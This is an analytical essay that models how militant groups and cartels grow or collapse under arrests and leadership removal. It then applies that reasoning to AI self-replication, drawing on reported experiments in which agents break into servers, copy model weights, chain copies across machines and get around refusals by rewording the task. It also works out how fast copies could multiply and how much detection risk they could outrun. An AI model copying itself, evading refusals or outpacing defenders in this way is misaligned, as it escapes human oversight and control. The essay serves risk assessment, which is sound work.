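- Incapacitation, ηCᵢ/C. The state arrests a fixed number of members, η, of about 110 a week. C is the membership of all the cartels together, and each cartel bears its share of the arrests.
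- Conflict, θ Σ CᵢCⱼSᵢⱼ. Cartels kill one another's members at a rate that rises with the size of both sides. Sᵢⱼ is larger if the two fight in many states and smaller if cartel i has many allies.
- Saturation, ωCᵢ². Large cartels lose people through dropouts and internal splits, and this loss grows with the square of their size. It is the same as the crowding term in Verhulst's original equation.

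In the model, the number of arrests is fixed, so a member's chance of arrest falls as the cartels grow, from about 4.9% in 2012 to 3.4% in 2021.

Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimate that Mexico's cartels grew from 115,000 members in 2012 to 175,000 (range 160,000 to 185,000) in 2022. In 2021 they recruited about 19,200 people and lost 6,300 to fighting and 5,700 to arrest. About 285,000 people belonged to a cartel at some point in the decade, and by its end about 17% of them were dead and 20% were in prison, according to Complexity Science Hub's *Curbing the violence by Mexican cartels*.

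The yearly figures don't list dropouts separately, but they show fewer recruits than a weekly rate of 2.52 per 1,000 members would give. The gap was about 1,500 people in 2012 and 3,200 in 2021. It grew with the square of membership, as losses through saturation do, so the researchers had probably already subtracted dropouts from the recruitment figures. If so, the cartels lost more than half as many people through saturation in 2021 as through arrest.

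The study's best-known claim is that the cartels would have collapsed unless they recruited at least 350 to 370 people a week. That figure seems too high. Deaths and arrests came to about 230 a week in 2021, so 230 recruits a week, beyond those needed to replace dropouts, would have kept membership steady. The higher figure is roughly how many people the cartels recruited each week while growing by about 7,000 members a year.

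### Would more arrests have shrunk the cartels?

Prieto-Curiel and colleagues used the model to compare three futures. The changes below are from 2022 to 2027, and casualties include people who go missing.

| Scenario | Cartel members | Weekly casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | +26% | +40% |
| Arrests double | +6% | +8% |
| Recruitment halves | −11% | −25% |

They conclude that arresting more people would not shrink the cartels, though in their model it does slow the cartels' growth. Doubling arrests leaves the cartels 6% larger in 2027 than in 2022, but about 16% smaller than they would otherwise have been, and growing by only about 2,000 people a year. Based on the model's numbers, somewhat under two and a half times as many arrests as in 2021 would have stopped the growth.

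The comparison also favours recruitment policy because it tests a larger change to recruitment than to arrests. Halving recruitment keeps nearly 10,000 people a year out of the cartels, whereas doubling arrests removes an extra 5,700. The study doesn't estimate the cost of either change, so it can't show which is the better use of money.

Recruitment still matters mathematically. With a single cartel, the model reduces to removing a fixed number of members each week from a logistic population, and arrests eliminate the cartel, whatever its starting size, once they exceed ρ²/4ω a week. This threshold rises with the square of the recruitment rate, so a cartel that recruits 10% faster can withstand 21% more arrests.

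Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, makes a more basic criticism. If we add up all the cartels and ignore the small saturation term, the change in membership in the model is just recruits minus arrests and deaths. We can use arrests and deaths to work out how many recruits the cartels needed to stay the same size, but not how many members did the recruiting. A population of 100,000 that recruits 1% of its number gains 1,000 people, and so does a population of 50,000 that recruits 2%.

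The figures for cartel deaths and arrests are partly guesses. The researchers assumed that 10% of Mexico's killed and missing and 5% of its new prisoners were cartel members. They varied the resulting totals, which gave the range of 160,000 to 185,000. Rojas objects that nobody can get the true shares from official statistics. He also points out that the conflict term needs 22,350 values of Sᵢⱼ, all of which come from a formula the researchers chose.

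Prieto-Curiel defended the estimate in The Washington Times (2024), arguing that the total must be close to 175,000 because smaller cartels would have collapsed and much larger ones would have grown too fast. This argument works if we already know the recruitment rate, but Rojas says the rate can't be determined from the data. If the cartels had half as many members in 2021, but lost the same number of people and grew by the same percentage, they would have had to recruit the equivalent of about 18% of their membership that year instead of 11%, which is quite possible.

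This is the more important uncertainty for premise 1, because the rate per member determines how quickly a group can rebuild. The model also holds ρ constant, so its cartels can't respond to heavier losses by recruiting harder. If real cartels can, the fitted rate reflects how many people they wanted to recruit and may be well below the highest rate they could reach.

Rojas's other objection is that cutting recruitment can't be the "only way", because social programmes can keep young people out of the cartels while the police arrest more of those already in them. This seems clearly right, and the model supports it, since both changes reduce membership.

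The economists and drug-policy researchers Jonathan Caulkins, Beau Kilmer and Peter Reuter were more positive about the study, crediting it with the first systematic estimates of cartel size. But they noted that it leaves out drug prices, the difference between part-time and full-time members, members' jobs, and their reasons for joining, according to CISSM's *UMD Distinguished University Professor Co-Authors 'Science' Perspective on Proposed Model for Measuring Cartel Activity*. The study could count a farmer who grows poppies for a few weeks a year the same as a full-time gunman.

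Prisoners who rejoin are also missing. Prieto-Curiel puts the average sentence for a cartel member at about eight years, and says that many go back afterwards because nobody else will hire them. If that average is right, around 110 former members a week could have been leaving prison by 2020. Each one who rejoined would count as a recruit, even though the cartel had already found, vetted and trained them.

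Events since 2023 have not followed the forecast. Official figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Mexico says violence is plunging. But the data is complicated* (2026) show Mexico's homicides falling from 87 a day in September 2024 to 52 in December 2025, while the government reported a big increase in arrests. La Razón's *Disminuyen 51% homicidios con CSP* (2026) reports a further fall to 42.5 a day by July 2026.

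Mexico's fall in homicides is some evidence that tougher policing can reduce killing, but it is weak evidence about the size of the cartels. The official count of missing people has passed 133,000 and is still rising, and some of them may be uncounted murder victims. A security analyst in The Independent's *Mexico boasts sharp decline in homicides, but analysts urge caution* suggests that violence may have fallen where one group has beaten its rivals. If so, the cartels would be losing fewer members in fights with one another and might well be growing.

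### Groups that outgrew their losses

Some human groups grow much faster than the cartels. The estimated number of foreigners who had gone to fight in Syria and Iraq rose from about 5,000 in the first half of 2013 to about 20,000 at the end of 2014, doubling roughly every ten months. These are running totals of arrivals, so they include people who had since died or gone home, and they cover every militant group in the war. But at least 30% of the people who arrived in that period joined the Islamic State. At the cartels' fitted recruitment rate, membership would take more than five years to double even if nobody died, left or went to prison.

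Territory probably explains much of this difference. Islamic State officials could process recruits at known border posts, while a group like ETA had to do everything in secret. If secrecy slows recruitment, then suppression partly limits how fast human groups grow, and that limit weakens when a group captures a safe area.

Money also helps these groups recruit. Ledgers that the Mexican authorities reportedly found in 2026 show the Jalisco cartel paying lookouts as little as $140 a week, when the legal minimum wage was about $90. Plenty of young men evidently take a dangerous job for an extra $50 a week, so ordinary recruits can't be very scarce.

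The supply of recruits can also shrink. *Terrorism: Mechanisms of Radicalization Processes, Control of Contagion and Counter-Terrorist Measures*, a simulation study cited here as *Terrorism* (2009), compares Peru's Shining Path, which collapsed, with Hezbollah in Lebanon, which survived similar counter-terrorist measures. Shining Path had taxed the farmers who supported it and expanded into cities where it had little support, so its pool of recruits had already shrunk before it collapsed. This fits Gutfraind's model, which implies that an organisation collapses if its overall strength and its supply of foot soldiers decline together.

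Recruitment therefore limits the growth of human groups, but how much depends on how quickly they lose members. Mexico's cartels recruited slowly, adding about one new member a year for every nine they had. They still grew for a decade because the state arrested only about one member in thirty each year. If the estimates are right, and killings between rival cartels had continued at the same rate, arresting one in thirteen each year would have stopped their growth.

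## Whether removing skilled members weakens a group

In the model of Mexico's cartels, every member counts equally, so arresting a street lookout weakens a cartel as much as arresting its chemist. Under premise 2, removals work because skilled people are slow to replace, so losing the chemist should matter far more.

The best-known case for this view comes from Avi Dicter, who ran Israel's internal security service, the Shin Bet, from 2000 to 2005. In *Israel's Lessons for Fighting Terrorists and Their Implications for the United States*, Dicter and Byman (2006) argue that "there is a bottom to the barrel of skilled terrorists", however many people are willing to join. These leaders, bomb-makers, trainers, document forgers and recruiters need many months and sometimes years to learn their work. If a government removes them faster than the group can train others, the group ends up with too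 few to function, even if some are never caught. Those still at large are too busy hiding to plan anything ambitious, and too afraid of exposure to trust one another.

### Hamas in the second intifada

Dicter and Byman's main evidence is the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. They say that Hamas, the Islamist group behind many of the suicide bombings, had plenty of recruits but few experienced people to train, equip and direct them. Byman (2006) writes in *Do Targeted Killings Work?* that one such person, Salah Shehada, directed up to 52 operations in the last two years of his life, killing 236 people. Israel killed Shehada in July 2002.

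As arrests and targeted killings became more frequent in 2004, Hamas's attacks from the West Bank became amateurish and killed few Israelis. The Brookings Institution's *Targeted Killing American Style* reports that Israeli deaths fell from 172 in 2002 to fewer than 40 in 2005, and that they fell during periods when Hamas was attempting more attacks. This is the best evidence for premise 2. If Hamas had run short of volunteers or its supporters had lost heart, attempts should have fallen too. A group with many angry recruits and few skilled members would make more attempts and kill fewer people.

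Better defences would have the same effect, and Israel was building them at the same time. Attackers from the northern West Bank killed more than 500 Israelis between 2000 and 2005, 90% of them in the three years before Israel completed its security barrier there in October 2003. Checkpoints also stopped attacks, sometimes by accident. Palestinian prisoners told interrogators that they had called off attacks because a checkpoint seemed unusually alert, when it was operating normally.

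But the barrier can't explain when the decline began. Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues (2005) found in *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?* that suicide bombings increased until March 2002 and then fell steeply until the end of 2003, so most of the fall came before Israel finished the northern section. The timing fits the army's return to West Bank towns in April 2002 much better. Soldiers and police could then reach suspects within minutes instead of planning a raid from outside, and they made many more arrests. The low death toll in 2005 may also be due to a truce that the Palestinian groups had agreed to by then.

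Dicter thinks that the barrier and the arrests worked together. Only a very skilled terrorist could get a bomb past the barrier into an Israeli city, and the arrests left fewer terrorists with that much skill. This reading of the evidence seems right to me only if we drop the idea that every group needs a fixed amount of skill.

Better defences raise the skill an attack requires, so they can leave a group short of people with enough skill even if none of its members are arrested.

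The speed of arrests also seems to matter. In the talk *Fighting Islamist Terrorists* (Dicter and Byman, 2005), Dicter recalled that the Shin Bet arrested 200 to 250 people in Hamas's Gaza network in about 1992. Nearly all were still in prison in 2005, yet Palestinian suicide bombings began in 1993 and became more frequent. In 1996 the Palestinian Authority jailed close to 400 people in Gaza in a single month, and by Dicter's account that ended the wave. A new one began in September 2000. Dicter likened terrorists to barrels of oil, which have a bottom, and terrorism to the oil field, which nobody can close. The 1992 and 1996 arrests differed in more than speed, because Palestinian police knew Gaza far better than the Shin Bet did.

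### Arrests and killings compared

Several studies of the intifada suggest that arrests and killings did not work about equally well. Lost skill is therefore probably not the whole explanation for their effects, since a group loses a bomb-maker's skill whether the bomb-maker is dead or in prison.

Kaplan and colleagues modeled the "terror stock", the number of terrorists available to plan and carry out suicide bombings. Recruitment adds to the stock, arrests and killings subtract from it, and the rate of attacks depends on its size. When they fitted the model to three years of data, the recruits who joined after each killing outnumbered the people it removed. *Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel* reports a similar result from monthly data for 2001 to 2003. Preventive arrests appeared to lower the rate of bombings, while bombings seemed to increase after targeted killings.

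Researchers disagree about the effects of Israel's targeted killings. Hafez and Hatfield (2006), in *Do Targeted Assassinations Work?*, found that the killings neither raised nor lowered Palestinian violence in the short or long run. Jaeger and Paserman (2009), in *Shape of Things to Come*, found that fewer Israelis died in the first week after Israel killed a Palestinian leader. They also found that intended Palestinian violence rose with targeted killings when there were few of them and fell when there were many, which fits Dicter's emphasis on pace.

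Kirchofer's *Targeted Killings and Compellence* quotes the political scientist Steven David, who saw no compelling evidence that Israel's targeted killings had reduced the threat. David noted that Palestinian attacks had killed nearly 500 Israelis by May 2002, after eighteen months of targeted killings on an unprecedented scale. But that count stops two months after suicide bombings peaked, just as they were starting to decline.

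Cause and effect are hard to separate in these data. Jaeger and Paserman found that Israel killed more Palestinians after fatal suicide attacks, so killings and bombings would cluster even if killings prevented some bombings. The advantage of arrests is easier to believe because prisoners give information that leads to further arrests. Dichter and Byman prefer arrests for this reason. They especially value arresting couriers, who often know people in several cells and carry documents or money that help to convict them. Couriers need little training, so the damage from losing one has little to do with scarce skill.

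### Successors who were as good or worse

An essay in Boston Review describes cases where removing leaders seems to have achieved little. After the United States killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, an even more dangerous deputy took over. In Somalia, an American air strike killed al-Shabaab's commander, Aden Hashi Ayro, in 2008. His successor, Ahmed Godane, allied the group with al-Qaeda. After the Americans killed Godane in 2014, an even more determined extremist replaced him.

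American soldiers in Iraq described the same pattern among the cells that planted roadside bombs. They told the defence analyst Rex Rivolo that a day after they killed a cell leader, a younger, smarter one would take over, out for revenge. This may be partly because the soldiers' operations would tend to catch careless leaders first. Dicter and Byman concede that killing unprotected people isn't difficult. Hamas had to get its bombers through a barrier, so it probably depended much more on a few experts than the Iraqi cells, which worked close to home and attacked vehicles that had to use the roads.

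Even in Hamas, though, a skill could survive the loss of a skilled member. In 1996 Israel killed Yahya Ayyash, who was nicknamed "the Engineer" for his skill at building bombs. Hamas responded with four suicide attacks, according to Byman's Foreign Affairs article, so it evidently still had people who could make bombs. Israel had more success against Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Killing its head, Fathi Shikaki, in 1995 disrupted the group for several years.

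Groups can also recruit people who already have the skills they need. Al-Qaeda gained a pilot this way when Hani Hanjour arrived at one of its camps with a licence. Benmelech and Berrebi examined every Palestinian suicide attacker who struck Israeli targets between 2000 and 2006. They found that high unemployment let groups recruit more educated, mature and experienced attackers, who went on to attack more important targets. A group that would need years to train replacements for its skilled members may therefore find them much faster in a recession.

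### Three studies of leadership removal

Individual cases can support either side, so researchers have looked for an average effect across many groups. Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* covers 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008. Each had carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal, or was on a major state's list of terrorist organisations. Price counted a group as ended once it had gone two years without a violent attack. Groups whose top leader had been killed by a government or imprisoned were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as other groups, depending on how long Price assumed the effect lasted. Losing a leader in its first year made a group nearly nine times as likely to end, but the effect was about half as large for a ten-year-old group.

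Such comparisons can mislead because governments may catch leaders most easily when a group is already failing, in which case the removal is a symptom of decline rather than a cause. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* tried to avoid this problem by comparing successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones, since luck often determines which attempts succeed. In 1916, for example, agents working for the American army poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill.

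Johnston found 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders in a set of 90 campaigns against insurgents between 1975 and 2003, and 46 of them succeeded. A campaign was about 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed, and the government was about 32 points more likely to win. These are large effects, because only about 9% of campaigns ended in an average year. The successful and failed attempts were similar in most respects that Johnston could measure, though the successes tended to occur in countries with larger populations.

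In *Leadership Decapitation*, Jordan studied 1,276 arrests and killings of leaders between 1970 and 2016 and found instead that groups that had lost leaders were no more likely to end than groups that hadn't. Their activity didn't significantly decline either. Large, old, Islamist and separatist groups were especially resilient, and the most active groups became more active. Jordan argues that some groups, like bureaucracies, divide up tasks and follow written procedures, so a new person can step into a job, and that popular support supplies the new people.

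Price and Jordan contradict each other on some points. Price found that a group's size made no difference to its survival, and that religious groups were almost five times as likely as nationalist ones to end after losing a leader. The findings may differ partly because the two counted different people. Price included only top leaders or co-leaders and had 204 removals, about a sixth as many as Jordan, who probably also counted people further down the ranks. If so, losing its top leader may endanger a group even though losing senior people in general doesn't.

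Johnston's comparison is the most convincing of the three on cause and effect, and it suggests that removing a top leader helps governments. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because a top leader holds factions together, settles disputes and gives followers someone to believe in, which a training course can't teach. Sri Lanka's JVP, a communist group, collapsed in both of its uprisings after the authorities captured its leader, Rohana Wijeweera, because his subordinates couldn't carry out the plans. No study of comparable size has tested what happens when a group loses its bomb-makers or forgers but keeps its leader.

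### Leaders and foot soldiers

Gutfraind approaches the problem with a model that separates skilled members from the rest. L is the number of leaders, a category that includes weapons experts, financiers and anyone else with much more experience than a new recruit. F is the number of foot soldiers. With ρ as the recruitment rate, as in the cartel model, the equations are:

dL/dt = pF − dL − b

dF/dt = ρ(mL + F) − dF − k

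Foot soldiers become leaders at rate p, through training or experience. Leaders and foot soldiers both drop out at rate d. The government removes b leaders and k foot soldiers per unit of time, however large the group is. One leader contributes as much to the group's strength as m foot soldiers, so a group with L leaders and F foot soldiers has strength mL + F. Recruitment is proportional to that strength because successful attacks attract new people.

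For any fixed b and k, there is a threshold that Gutfraind calls the sink line. A group below it collapses and a group above it eventually grows, even if the two start out almost the same size. Which side a group is on depends on its numbers of both leaders and foot soldiers, so a fall in the number of leaders can be misleading.

Suppose a group has 60 leaders and 60 foot soldiers, and a leader is worth five foot soldiers, so its strength is 360. Each year it recruits one person for every five units of strength, promotes one foot soldier in twenty and loses a tenth of its members as dropouts. The government removes five leaders and 40 foot soldiers a year. These numbers are invented, but they show what can happen (figures rounded):

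| | Start | After 3.3 years | After 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 60 | 43 | 38 |
| Foot soldiers | 60 | 125 | 175 |
| Strength | 360 | 338 | 363 |

Strength falls for more than three years and the number of leaders falls for almost seven, while the number of foot soldiers nearly triples. A government that watched only the first two figures would think it was winning. By the end of the decline in leaders, enough foot soldiers are becoming leaders to replace the losses, and all three figures grow from then on.

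If the government had removed six leaders a year from the start instead of five, or 43 foot soldiers instead of 40, the group would have collapsed. Removing one leader therefore does as much to destroy the group as removing about three foot soldiers, although a leader adds five times as much to its current strength as a foot soldier does. Gutfraind's proof implies that a leader's advantage over a foot soldier is always smaller when measured by the effect of removal than by current strength, because foot soldiers can become leaders.

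Premise 2 therefore depends on p, the rate of promotion. When promotion is slow and recruitment is fast, Gutfraind finds that governments do better to target leaders, as Dicter and Byman recommend. When promotion is fast, governments do better to target foot soldiers before they become leaders. The model leaves out limits on money and weapons, and it assumes that removing members doesn't anger others into joining.

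Dropouts can matter more than either kind of removal. In this example, the group would collapse without any arrests if the dropout rate rose from 0.1 to above about 0.345 a year. Amnesties could help raise the rate, and so could making life in the group miserable.

### Removals that create recruits

The bomb that killed Shehada also killed 14 other people, including his daughter. Israeli intelligence had wrongly believed the neighbouring buildings were empty. *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard* (Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman, 2009) models how such mistakes affect an insurgency.

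In their model, I is the number of insurgents hidden in a population of size P. G is the size of the government's force, and γ is the rate at which each member of that force hits someone. A share μ of the hits, which represents the quality of intelligence, lands on insurgents. The rest land at random, so each of them has only a chance of I/P of hitting an insurgent. When the victim is a bystander, the insurgency gains θ recruits on average. In its simplest form, the equation for insurgent numbers is:

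dI/dt = −γG[μ + (1 − μ)I/P] + θγG(1 − μ)(1 − I/P)

The first term is the insurgents removed, by good intelligence or by luck. The second is the recruits created by harm to bystanders. When few insurgents remain, I/P is close to zero, and the equation reduces to γG[θ(1 − μ) − μ]. The insurgency dies out only if this is negative, which requires:

μ > θ/(1 + θ)

If harming bystanders produces one recruit for every four harmed, θ is 0.25 and the government needs to hit the right person more than 20% of the time. If it produces one recruit for every bystander harmed, the government needs to be right more than half the time. The size of the force, G, multiplies both terms and so doesn't affect the threshold. Sending twice as many troops with the same intelligence only makes the insurgency reach its final size twice as fast.

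When intelligence (μ) is below the threshold, the insurgency settles at a steady share of the population. With θ at 0.25 and μ at 19%, just below the threshold, that share is about 1.2%, or 12,000 insurgents in a population of a million. Raising μ by slightly more than one percentage point would eliminate them all.

However, intelligence is unlikely to stay constant. Kress and Szechtman argue that it gets worse as the insurgency shrinks, because fewer insurgents leave fewer traces and people have fewer chances to report them. If intelligence approaches zero as the insurgency does, the government removes almost no insurgents but keeps harming bystanders, and the insurgency grows again. It then settles at roughly the size where intelligence is just good enough for removals to offset recruitment. Even under assumptions that favour the government, force can contain such an insurgency but can't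 end it.

This conclusion assumes that the government keeps attacking people at the same rate even when it has almost no idea who the insurgents are. If it held its fire, it would create fewer recruits, but it still couldn't find the last insurgents. The weaker conclusion, that the removal rate h falls as a group shrinks, is therefore more secure than the claim that force always brings the group back. It also gives a reason for containment that doesn't depend on skill, since every insurgent in the model is the same.

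### Scarce skill, scarce numbers or time in hiding

Hamas had more willing recruits than it could use, so a shortage of people doesn't explain what happened to it. The number of members matters more for groups like the cartels, whose ordinary members need little training. It also matters over the long run in Gutfraind's model, because new leaders come from the foot soldiers.

A shortage of skilled members explains the fall in deaths per attempted attack better than any other factor on the Palestinian side, but only in combination with the barrier and checkpoints, which made attacks harder. It doesn't explain why arrests seem to have worked better than killings, and it doesn't fit the cells in Iraq that replaced their leaders overnight.

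Targeted killings may weaken a group most by forcing its leaders to spend time hiding. Byman, one of five specialists Zenko consulted for *Ask the Experts*, says the biggest impact is often in what the group doesn't do. Its leaders keep moving, avoid telephones and large gatherings of followers, and waste effort hunting for traitors. After Israel killed two Hamas leaders in 2004, the third refused to reveal who he was. He could still give orders, but it is hard to inspire people anonymously.

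Johnston's results limit this explanation. A leader who narrowly survives an attempt has strong reason to hide, yet failed attempts had no clear effect on whether a campaign ended. Hiding therefore seems better at keeping a group weak, which is all that degradation aims to do, than at ending it.

Hiding also contributes to the shortage of skilled members. Al-Qaeda trained tens of thousands of people while it had safe camps in Afghanistan, but a bomb-maker who has to move every few nights can't hold classes. In Gutfraind's terms, pressure lowers p as well as removing people. According to Premise 2, removals work because skilled members are replaced slowly, but that slow replacement is partly a result of the removals. A group that could replace its losses with fully trained members would avoid the shortage, but it would still have to spend time and effort avoiding the next removal.

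## What it takes to add one AI copy

According to premise 3, an AI population can replace a lost member with one that has exactly the same knowledge whenever it manages to start a copy. A militant group can't do this when it loses a bomb-maker.

Copying a model requires no training. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes that an agent with access to a computer's files could copy the file that holds its own weights and start a new instance from it, and that the copy would be perfect. In the paper's experiments, each model instead writes the program that trains its successor from scratch, which is slower and closer to how a militant group trains a recruit. This is practical because the models are tiny, with between 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. The models in the rest of this section have billions of parameters, and training one from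 scratch takes a data centre.

A copy has the same weights as the copy that made it, so it doesn't need the vetting a stranger would. It needs a machine, the weights, working software and something to do. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) splits the job into four steps, all of which must succeed. The agent gets access to the machine, moves its weights and code there, gets the model running, and starts the agent software through which the model receives instructions and acts on them.

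### Tests of the parts and of the whole

RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, measured the steps separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, passed in 15 of the 20 families of tasks, and in 9 of them on the hardest versions. To pass, a model needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which it would have if only 7% of its attempts worked. This is a reasonable standard for a model that can try again after a failure.

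The models could rent machines from cloud companies and get weights past simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up agents that kept running. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a similar pattern in its RepliBench results from the third quarter of 2025. The five best models were better at obtaining money and compute than at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to them. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate, because a model that can do each part may still fail to do them all in sequence.

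Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University, tested the whole sequence. They told 32 AI systems, each built around a different language model, to copy themselves onto a target machine, but didn't explain how. Eleven of the systems succeeded. The success rate was 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters and 70% for one with 123 billion.

Each system had only ten trials, so one that succeeded in seven of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* had already found statistical gaps in an earlier Fudan paper, which reported success rates of 50% and 90% for two models. The set-up is a bigger limitation, since the systems already had access to the target, a simulated machine on a laboratory server. They had to install themselves but didn't have to find a computer or break into it.

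Models' success rate on the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 the institute still thought models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

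Models have tried to replicate themselves in scenarios that give them a reason to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. Replication success rates translate into population growth only if the copies keep trying, either because a person told them to or because replicating serves an aim of their own.

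### Palisade's experiments

Palisade Research added the break-in. In more than 1,000 runs, which it reported in May 2026, an agent had to get into a vulnerable server, install a model there along with the software it needed, and get the new copy to answer a request. These are the results for the first target, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
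|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 runs | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
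| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The 81% is a success rate for installing a model from the Qwen family, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. Claude and GPT installed Qwen because they couldn't copy themselves, since Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their models on their own systems. The new Qwen copy had a success rate of 19%, and the population's growth would soon depend on that lower rate. The Qwen rows are therefore the relevant ones for premise 3.

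Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Palisade also ran a chain, in which each new copy had to attack the next machine. Starting from a single instruction on a machine in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B and its copies reached machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine. The researchers then stopped the experiment, while the last copy was still working and able to continue. At a success rate of 33% per step, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts, so the chain is evidence that copies of copies can replicate, but not that they usually would.

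Conditions favoured the models. Every target had one simple, deliberate flaw, lacked the defences that companies normally use, and stored login details in places where real servers rarely keep them. The researchers gave the models each target's address and made sure the target had suitable processors and enough disk space.

### Where the attempts failed

Militant groups lose many people between first contact and useful work, and copying has similar losses. Palisade recorded how far runs with Qwen3.5-122B got at each of three steps. The second and third steps started from machines that earlier successful runs had set up.

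| | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 47 | 114 | 94 |
| Took full control of the target | 30 | 107 | 90 |
| Started the copying stage | 15 | 57 | 29 |
| Moved the weights | 9 | 22 | 16 |
| Produced a working copy | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Success rate | 19% | 9% | 6% |

Breaking into a machine was easier for the agents than installing a working copy on it. By the third step, they took control of the target in 96% of runs, but only one in fifteen of those break-ins led to a working copy. Claude models had the same difficulty. Opus 4 took full control in all 36 of its runs and produced two copies, while Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and produced 29. Nearly all of the improvement over those nine months was therefore in installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine. Critics are right that the targets were too easy to break into, but harder targets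 would mostly reduce the number of successful break-ins, adding to the failures these models already had at installation.

Palisade attributes most of the later failures to file transfers that timed out and agents that filled their context windows, rather than to a lack of ability. The distinction hardly matters for growth, because an attempt that times out still adds no copy.

The success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 6% at the third, but this doesn't necessarily mean that copies get worse with each generation. The weights were identical throughout, the targets differed at every step, and there were so few successes that the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 33% at the first step and from 3% to 13% at the third. Later agents may also have lost time because earlier agents had arranged the machines in their own way, with files in odd places. If so, an inherited installation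 can hold a copy back even when its weights are unchanged.

The table also leaves out refusals. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs at the first step, none at the second and 78% at the third. If those runs count as failures, its success rates were 7%, 9% and 1%. A copy has the same weights as its parent, so it presumably has the same tendency to refuse, which could slow a population's growth considerably. But Palisade could get around many refusals by describing the task differently, and anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse.

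### Small models and the value of notes

More recent tests used much cheaper hardware. In Anthropic's October 2026 test, the open model GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and installed a much smaller model on each, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Anthropic calls this an upper bound on real-world success because the devices let the agent in without authentication. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, small enough that they might fit on household devices, could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence.

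Small models were slow to set up on such devices. Centrum.cz reports 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for a larger model, whereas Palisade's copies on data-centre processors took under an hour. Qwen3.5-9B got itself running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware that Anthropic tried.

The AI's success rate at setting itself up rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next. Premise 3 therefore isn't strictly true, because the weights don't contain all of the skill. Some of it comes from experience with particular machines, which a new copy lacks unless another copy passes it on. This does little to help the defender, because while a bomb-maker needs months to pass on what he knows, the notes are a text file that can be copied along with the weights.

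### From copying time to growth rate

Suppose an attempt takes one hour and produces a copy with probability p, every copy keeps trying, and failures have no consequences beyond the lost hour. The population then multiplies by 1 + p each hour, so its doubling time is ln 2/ln(1 + p) hours. That is 2.4 hours at a success rate of 33%, four hours at 19%, and about half a day at 6%. At Palisade's third step, six of 421 runs succeeded, with refusals included. Even at that rate, the population would double in about two days. Mexico's cartels, at their estimated recruitment rate, would take roughly a thousand times as long to double.

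A high failure rate is only a modest obstacle if each attempt takes few resources. An AI that fails in 94% of its attempts to copy itself wastes some hours of computing, while a militant group that failed to train 94% of its recruits would waste years of its trainers' time.

Failed attempts matter mainly because each one gives defenders another chance to notice. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q the chance that it leads defenders to find the copy that made it and shut it down. On average, a copy then makes 1/q attempts and leaves p/q new copies behind, so the population grows only if p is larger than q. With a 6% success rate, a population shrinks if each attempt carries more than a 6% risk of discovery, while one with an 81% success rate can grow at any risk below 81%.

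People disagree about how large q would be in practice. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who thought the test environments were too weakly defended, argues in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network for every new host would be very easy to notice. The agents in *personality self replicators* would avoid this because their defining files total only about 50 kilobytes, but they depend on a model that somebody else hosts.

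*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* argues in response that large transfers are routine on machines built for AI work, which are the machines a large model needs. It also cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour and a 6% success rate, a copy would produce around fifteen new copies in that time. But the ten-day figure comes from ordinary intrusions, and O'Reilly argues that intrusions involving such large transfers are much easier to spot.

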